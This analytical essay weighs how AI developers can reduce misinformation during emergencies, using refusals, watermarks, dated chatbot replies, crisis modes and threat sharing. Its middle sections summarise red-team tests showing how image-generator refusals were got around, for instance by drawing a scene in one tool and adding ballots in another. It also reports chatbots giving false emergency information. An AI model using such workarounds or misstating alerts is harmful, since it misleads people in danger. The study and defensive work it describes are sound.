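A family with twenty minutes to leave a flooding valley needs an accurate message from someone they trust. AI developers can't write that message, because they don't know which bridge is under water. They can help people find the message and make false ones harder to produce. But the same money and effort could help officials inform people sooner, so the benchmark for any measure a developer takes is how much good earlier official news would do.

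### What early official news can achieve

In July 1967, Chicago opened an office with a radio, a television, a large map and ten telephone lines, including direct lines to the police and the mayor's office. People who had heard a rumor about racial tension could call and ask whether it was true. By the end of the decade, about a hundred American cities had rumor control centers. Manuel Salinas, a former federal mediator, gave the example of callers who had heard that fifty cars were coming down the highway. The staff would check and tell them yes or no.

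The idea was older than Chicago's office. In *Rumor and Gossip*, Rosnow and Fine (1976) based their guidelines for such centers on the rumor clinics of the Second World War. Bertram Levine, who wrote a history of the federal mediation service, thought the centers played a vital role in limiting chaos during riots, though this was an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Cities often opened a center because tension was already rising, so even a helpful center could look useless compared with a calmer city that never needed one.

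Shibutani thought that official denials usually fail. His theory suggests that this is because people who hear what did not happen still want to know what did. Later research is slightly more encouraging. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) summarizes meta-analyses in which corrections reliably reduced false beliefs, though usually by a modest amount and sometimes not at all among committed believers. *Rumors on the Agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025) advises officials to avoid information vacuums and respond to people's worries with empathy. It also recommends "watchful waiting", since some rumors need no reply.

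A plain list of facts may do little for people who already suspect a plot. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with Americans who held conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Some read a list of the known facts, some discussed their theory with a chatbot, and others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The published comparisons imply that the list lowered belief in people's own theories by only about one point more, on a 100-point scale, than the unrelated chat did. However, these people had already settled on an explanation, and a parent who only wants to know whether a school is open should be much easier to satisfy.

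### Police rules since Southport

In August 2025, the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, issued interim guidance with the National Police Chiefs' Council to help police release some facts sooner. It encourages forces to confirm a suspect's ethnicity and nationality when they bring charges in a high-profile case, for example if false claims are raising tension (College of Policing, *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases*, 2025).

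Waiting until charge to release a suspect's details would have been too late in Southport, where a crowd attacked a mosque before prosecutors had charged anyone. The policing minister, Diana Johnson, agreed that misinformation could still spread before a charge, according to DESIblitz's *Police Told to Consider Revealing Ethnicity of Suspects*.

The full guidance, the College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes*, followed in February 2026 and goes further. Under it, forces may consider releasing a suspect's nationality or ethnicity on arrest in high-profile or sensitive cases, and should confirm it on charge. They normally name a suspect only on charge. A senior officer decides, in consultation with prosecutors, and must record the reasons.

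If disclosure on arrest is discretionary, people may still learn to take silence as evidence for a rumor, which is the problem the Liverpool case raised. A firm rule requiring disclosure after all serious attacks would avoid this, but the campaigner Zita Holbourne told the Morning Star that releasing the ethnicity of non-white suspects would fuel hatred.

Under another rule, when someone asks police whether they have arrested a particular person, officers should "neither confirm nor deny" it. The rule is sensible, because if police denied every wrong name, a reporter could read out a list and identify the arrested person by the name police didn't deny. But an innocent person whose name is spreading online may need a denial urgently. Senior officers can take extra steps in such a case, and at Southport the police did reject the false name.

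The effect of early official news also depends on whether people trust its source. According to Government Communications, around 30% of people in the UK trust the government. People may trust a fire service or a local doctor more, so the benchmark is an early answer from a source that the people asking will believe.

### Refusing to make the picture

A developer can make its image generator refuse to depict a current emergency. This affects supply but not demand or ambiguity. It therefore makes most sense if the supply account is right, or for scenes that old footage can't provide.

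The best recent evidence on refusals concerns elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026, and all of them produced fake election material. It ran its prompts again in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one of the companies.

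In the spring, the slower version of OpenAI's ChatGPT would not make a fake Homeland Security memo without a "fictional" watermark, but the faster version removed the watermark on request. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by October, the faster version produced a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused to make it. ChatGPT's other responses to prompts about election fraud were also cartoons.

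Two other products had become easier to misuse. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic but still carried an invisible watermark. The remaining generators changed little.

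Partial refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked Runway's image tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. Someone could presumably turn a ChatGPT cartoon into a photorealistic image in the same way.

These tests measured whether a tool would comply, but not whether fewer fakes reached voters. They also used election prompts, which are easier to recognize than prompts about a crisis. A developer can list ballot fraud as a sensitive topic months ahead, but can't predict a specific event such as a warehouse fire. A user can also leave the town's name out of the prompt, ask for dead birds outside a school, and add the name in the caption.

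Other tests suggest that people who meet a refusal can often go elsewhere:

- NewsGuard asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims from late 2025, and it made all 30 pictures at the first attempt.
- Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes a "patchwork of restrictions" across six generators that the Tow Center asked to put public figures at a protest.
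- Modi (2026) tested six chatbots with requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable.

People can also get around developers' measures by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what the models produce. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarizes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that misuse of these models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

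Refusals prevent more fakes when every large company adopts them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people each want to make a fake photograph of a fire, and 400 of them would use a generator that now refuses. If three quarters of those 400 switch to another product, the refusal prevents 100 fakes, or 10% of the total. If every large company refuses, the 50 people who already use open-weight models can still make their fakes, as can the one in five of the other 950 who install such a model. The total then falls to 240 fakes, a reduction of 76%.

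Strict rules therefore prevent far more fakes when companies agree on them than when one company adopts them alone. But the remaining 240 fakes would come from the most determined people, who may also work hardest to spread them. Some of the 760 people who gave up would post an old photograph of another fire instead.

Restrictions that stop only casual users can still help in a crisis. The people who asked Grok to sharpen the FBI's picture of Kirk's suspected killer mostly seemed to want to help, and few would have installed special software to do so. Refusing to "enhance" faces in photographs of unidentified suspects would have prevented many of those pictures. It would also have blocked little legitimate use, because no honest investigator could use such a picture.

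### What refusals cost

Broader refusals can hamper people who are trying to help. A newspaper may want a drawing of how a dam failed. An aid worker may need an evacuation notice in six languages within ten minutes, and a model that refuses anything resembling an emergency order will not write it.

Suppose a chatbot gets 2,000 requests for evacuation notices during a flood, and 10 of them come from people planning hoaxes. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 10% of the honest ones would block 9 malicious requests and 199 honest ones, or about 22 honest requests for every malicious one. The hoaxers can still type the notice themselves, which an aid worker who doesn't speak the language can't do.

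Limiting the style of pictures interferes less with legitimate uses than refusing to depict the subject. A cartoon of the failed dam would serve the newspaper nearly as well as a realistic picture, and few readers would mistake it for a photograph. Journalists who need realistic images for a reconstruction could use verified accounts, although small local newsrooms might struggle to get verified in time.

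### Labels that survive and labels that people check

Provenance data is attached to a file and records how someone made and edited it. It can reduce ambiguity only about where a picture came from, and it does not reduce the supply of fakes or the demand for news. Proving that AI made a picture does not settle whether the event it shows happened, as in the case of the couple at the Place de la République.

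Some forms of such data survive reposting better than others. A caption disappears when someone copies only the picture, and cropping can remove a visible watermark. A screenshot leaves out the signed record in a file, such as one that follows the industry standard C2PA. An invisible watermark like SynthID is in the picture itself and is harder to lose, so fact-checkers could still find it in the République picture.

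California now requires AI companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for this data. In the earlier Brennan tests, chatbots often failed to recognize pictures they had generated.

A label helps viewers only if several things go right in turn. Suppose 90% of fake pictures carry a mark, 80% of their copies keep it, platforms check half of those, and the warning appears in time for half of the views. Then viewers see a warning on 18% of views:

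0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18

Marking every fake would raise this only to 20%, while checking every marked copy would double it to 36%. If the real numbers are similar, developers who already mark their pictures should work on checking next, starting with their own chatbots.

Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, suggests that public agencies publish signed images too, so that people learn to recognize genuine ones. Photographs signed by cameras could also help against recycled footage, if the record includes the date. A chatbot could then point out that a "live" picture of a missile strike is two years old, which an AI label can't do because the picture is real.

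The main danger is that people read too much into missing data about a file's origin. An old phone may not sign its videos, and a witness may have good reasons to remove data that could identify them. A chatbot should therefore treat a detected AI mark as strong evidence that a picture is fake, but should not treat a missing mark as evidence that it is real.

### How a chatbot should answer before anyone knows

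On 29 July 2025, a powerful earthquake off the Russian coast triggered tsunami alerts around the Pacific. Beaty reports that Grok incorrectly told users the alerts had ended. This is one of the worst mistakes a chatbot can make in an emergency, because someone who believes it may go back to the beach.

Chatbots can reduce ambiguity for people when they ask a specific question, which is when an answer is most useful. The staff of the 1960s rumor centers did the same job, but they had a direct line to the police. A chatbot usually has only a search engine, so if someone asks about a rumor that fifty cars are on the highway, it can search for reports and find none, but it can't ask an officer to check.

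Four habits would make its replies safer:

1. It gives the time of its information. "The fire service had published no air readings at 2:10 pm" remains true at 4 pm, while "there are no air readings" may not.
2. It states what nobody has established yet, separately from what officials have confirmed.
3. It declines to name a suspect until the authorities have. A public warning about a wanted person is a sensible exception, which the British police rules also make.
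4. It sends people to a live official source, such as the alert page or a telephone line, for anything that could change before they act.

For the warehouse fire, a good early reply would give the time, report that the fire service has not yet tested the smoke, and pass on its standing advice to stay indoors and shut the windows. That advice applies whatever is burning, so it helps a family decide what to do before anyone knows whether the smoke is poisonous.

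Some products already show parts of this behavior. NewsGuard tested three voice assistants with 60 prompts about false claims. Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time, while ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claims in 22% and 23% of their replies. However, a product that declined everything would also withhold a genuine evacuation order. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that chatbots cite mostly government sources when answering ordinary questions during elections. But election offices publish their rules months in advance, whereas there may be no official page to cite an hour into a fire.

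Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute want developers to add prominent warnings. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* describes a pop-up telling users that they can't rely on a chatbot's results while an incident is unfolding. The article also reports that Grok wrongly labeled a genuine police video of a London protest as fake, and that the false claim drew two million views.

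A pop-up is easy to add and would do little harm, but people tend to ignore warnings that appear above every answer. It also leaves a confidently worded wrong reply on the screen. Changing the reply itself is better, though this is a judgment about design, because none of these sources reports an experiment that compares the two during a real emergency.

Sending people to official sources also has a drawback, because officials can be wrong or have something to hide. Hawaii's emergency agency issued a false missile alert, and Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated video of the strike on Evin prison. A chatbot that repeats such material as fact makes the error harder to challenge. It should instead attribute each claim to the body that made it and mention credible reports that contradict it. In a war, it should treat each government's statements as claims by an interested party.

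Developers could also help with the demand for information, which most other measures don't address. During a fire, they can see what people nearby are asking before the fire service can. They could send its press office a daily or hourly count of the most common questions, with no user data attached. The press office might learn, for example, that 3,000 people want to know whether the school is open and only 40 are asking who owns the warehouse. The old rumor centers collected this kind of information from their callers. The counts should leave out rare questions, because these could reveal who asked them.

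### DebunkBot and events that nobody understands yet

A chatbot can also try to change the minds of people who already believe a false story. The best-known example is DebunkBot, which researchers built to argue with people who believe conspiracy theories. Its effect was far larger than that of most corrections. Stockwell reports that in a test with 2,000 participants, a conversation with DebunkBot lowered their confidence in a theory by 20%, and some reductions lasted up to two months.

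In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues looked for the cause of the effect by removing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

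If DebunkBot changes people's minds mainly by giving them facts, it should work better against old conspiracy theories than new ones, and should be weakest during an information vacuum. It can draw on decades of investigation into President Kennedy's death, but an hour after an attack, investigators have published nothing and the AI has few facts to use.

The experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings tested part of this prediction. Costello and colleagues began the Trump study three days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motive. The debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theories by 7.0 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. In the Kirk study, which ran six to eight days after the killing, it lowered belief by 7.5 points.

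These effects, at 0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations, are smaller than the 0.79 and 1.15 found in the original DebunkBot experiments. The samples and events differ, so the comparison is rough.

The AI's approach also varied with how much evidence was available. In the Trump conversations, it relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about old theories. It put more emphasis on how much was still unknown and asked people what evidence would change their minds. In the Kirk conversations, where more facts were available, its approach was closer to the usual one. The Trump conversations did not measurably raise trust in the official explanation of the shooting, possibly because there was almost no official explanation at the time.

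A lack of facts weakens debunking but doesn't make it useless. However, three days is a long time in a crisis. The Southport riot broke out about a day after the attack, and nobody has tested the method in the first hours. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a frightened or angry person would have to choose to argue with a chatbot.

A more basic objection to debunking early is that some rumors are true. Suppose ten rumors are circulating an hour after the warehouse catches fire, and two are correct, including one that a tank is leaking. An AI told to argue against all ten could talk people out of leaving. Developers should instruct the AI to help people see what is and isn't known, whether that makes them more or less likely to believe a rumor, and to leave persuasion until investigators have evidence.

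### Temporary crisis settings

Developers could reserve the strictest behavior for emergencies and switch it off afterwards. Beaty proposes a "crisis mode" for social media platforms, which would slow the spread of posts with hazard keywords in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of search results, and make people click through a warning before they repost unverified material. Beaty would also suspend payments for unverified viral posts, which goes further than X's rule on war videos. The European Union's Digital Services Act can already require large platforms to adapt in an emergency.

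A crisis setting could require a chatbot to run a new search for every question about the event, timestamp each reply and withhold suspects' names. For an image generator, it could restrict realistic pictures of the affected place. The setting should cover a particular event and area and expire after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless someone renews it.

Deciding when to switch on a crisis measure is hard. Suppose software monitors sudden jumps in questions about a place and detects 10,000 a year, of which 20 are caused by real crises and the rest by football matches, storms and celebrity news. If it switches the measure on for 90% of the crises and 1% of the other jumps, it will respond to 18 crises and about 100 false alarms, so only about 15% of activations would be justified.

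That would be tolerable for a forced search and a timestamp, which do no harm on the night of a football match, but it would be a poor basis for blocking pictures of a whole city. The low-risk changes can therefore start automatically, while a person on duty should approve those that could do more harm. That person needs to be available at any hour and have the power to act without waiting for a committee.

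Governments may press for these settings when it suits them. During a violent protest, officials could ask for a mode that favors police statements just as people are filming police violence. Developers should publish when and where they activate a setting, who requested it and what it changes, so that others can object. An undisclosed setting that favors the official account would confirm distrustful users' suspicions.

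### Sharing reports between developers

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles for them. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them, according to Ahmed. When OpenAI closes such accounts, the operatives can move to a competitor that knows nothing about them.

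According to Think Digital Partners, the Turing Institute's researchers want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, to create new channels for sharing threat intelligence. They also want formal arrangements for companies to share data with the government during a crisis. Sharing can reduce the supply of fakes by helping a second company block the same people. If a shared report includes a digital fingerprint of a known fake, it can also reduce ambiguity, because other companies' chatbots can then recognize the picture.

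A useful crisis report would be short. It would include the file's fingerprint, the false claim attached to it, the evidence that the file is fake, how confident the sender is, and the time. It would leave out users' conversations, which other companies rarely need and which could expose witnesses or journalists.

A crisis report would have to arrive within minutes to help people who must decide by three o'clock, much faster than a report about a network of invented journalists would need to. The forum's members also can't act for companies outside it or for anyone running an open-weight model.

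Sharing reports between companies can spread mistakes. At present, someone who asks three chatbots about a video may get three different answers, which at least suggests that the answer is uncertain. If one company wrongly reports a genuine video as fake and the others copy the verdict, all three chatbots will give the same wrong answer, and a witness's real footage could lose its credibility everywhere at once. Each company should check the evidence in the reports it receives, and the sender should be able to withdraw a report as quickly as it sent it.

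### One afternoon at the warehouse

The warehouse fire shows how quickly the useful measures change. Suppose it starts at one o'clock, the parents still decide at three, and the air readings still come at six.

Developers have to do much of their work before the fire. By one o'clock it is too late to start watermarking pictures, agree with the fire service on how chatbots will receive its bulletins, or choose who can approve a crisis setting.

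At 1:15, the first residents ask a chatbot about the smoke. No reports exist yet, so an ordinary search may turn up a different fire. Full Fact found that Grok had wrongly identified a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. At this point, the chatbot can help by giving a dated reply that includes the fire service's standing advice and notes that there are no reports yet. The jump in questions also triggers the forced search.

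By 1:40, the developer can tell the fire service that most people are asking about the school. This may be the developer's most useful contribution that day, because the press office had been preparing a statement about road closures.

At two o'clock, the owner of a local Facebook page asks an AI image generator for a picture of dead birds outside the school. A refusal can prevent the picture, if the generator connects the request with the fire. If it doesn't and the picture appears at 2:05, later refusals can only prevent further versions. A chatbot that checks for watermarks can tell a worried parent within seconds that AI made the picture. The developer can also send the picture's digital fingerprint to other companies, though few of them will act before three.

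At 2:30, the fire service announces that it will not have readings until six, that the school has shut its windows and kept the children inside, and that parents should not drive through the smoke. The statement doesn't settle whether the smoke is poisonous, but it tells parents whether to drive to the school. If people see it, it will help more than any measure a developer has taken. A chatbot that still relies on its 1:15 search will now do harm by reporting that officials have said nothing.

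Nothing after three o'clock can change what the parents decided, but the picture will keep spreading. Beaty notes that a typical viral post can collect half of its engagement in under two hours. If this picture takes exactly two hours and follows the usual half-life curve, it will have drawn about 27% of its engagement by three and about 74% by six. A label that appears at six can affect only the last quarter of the engagement, which comes mostly from people who live far from the school.

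The readings arrive at six. People who asked earlier may not ask again, so a chatbot that told someone the answer was unknown should offer to send them the result. If the readings show that the smoke was dangerous after all, the chatbot should send that result just as promptly, even though it will embarrass the fire service and start the picture of the birds circulating again.

By the next morning, the crisis setting should have expired, and people will be asking who started the warehouse fire. Investigators may need weeks to find out. Until then, a chatbot can explain what they are examining and when they expect to report. The fire becomes a suitable subject for DebunkBot only after they publish their evidence.
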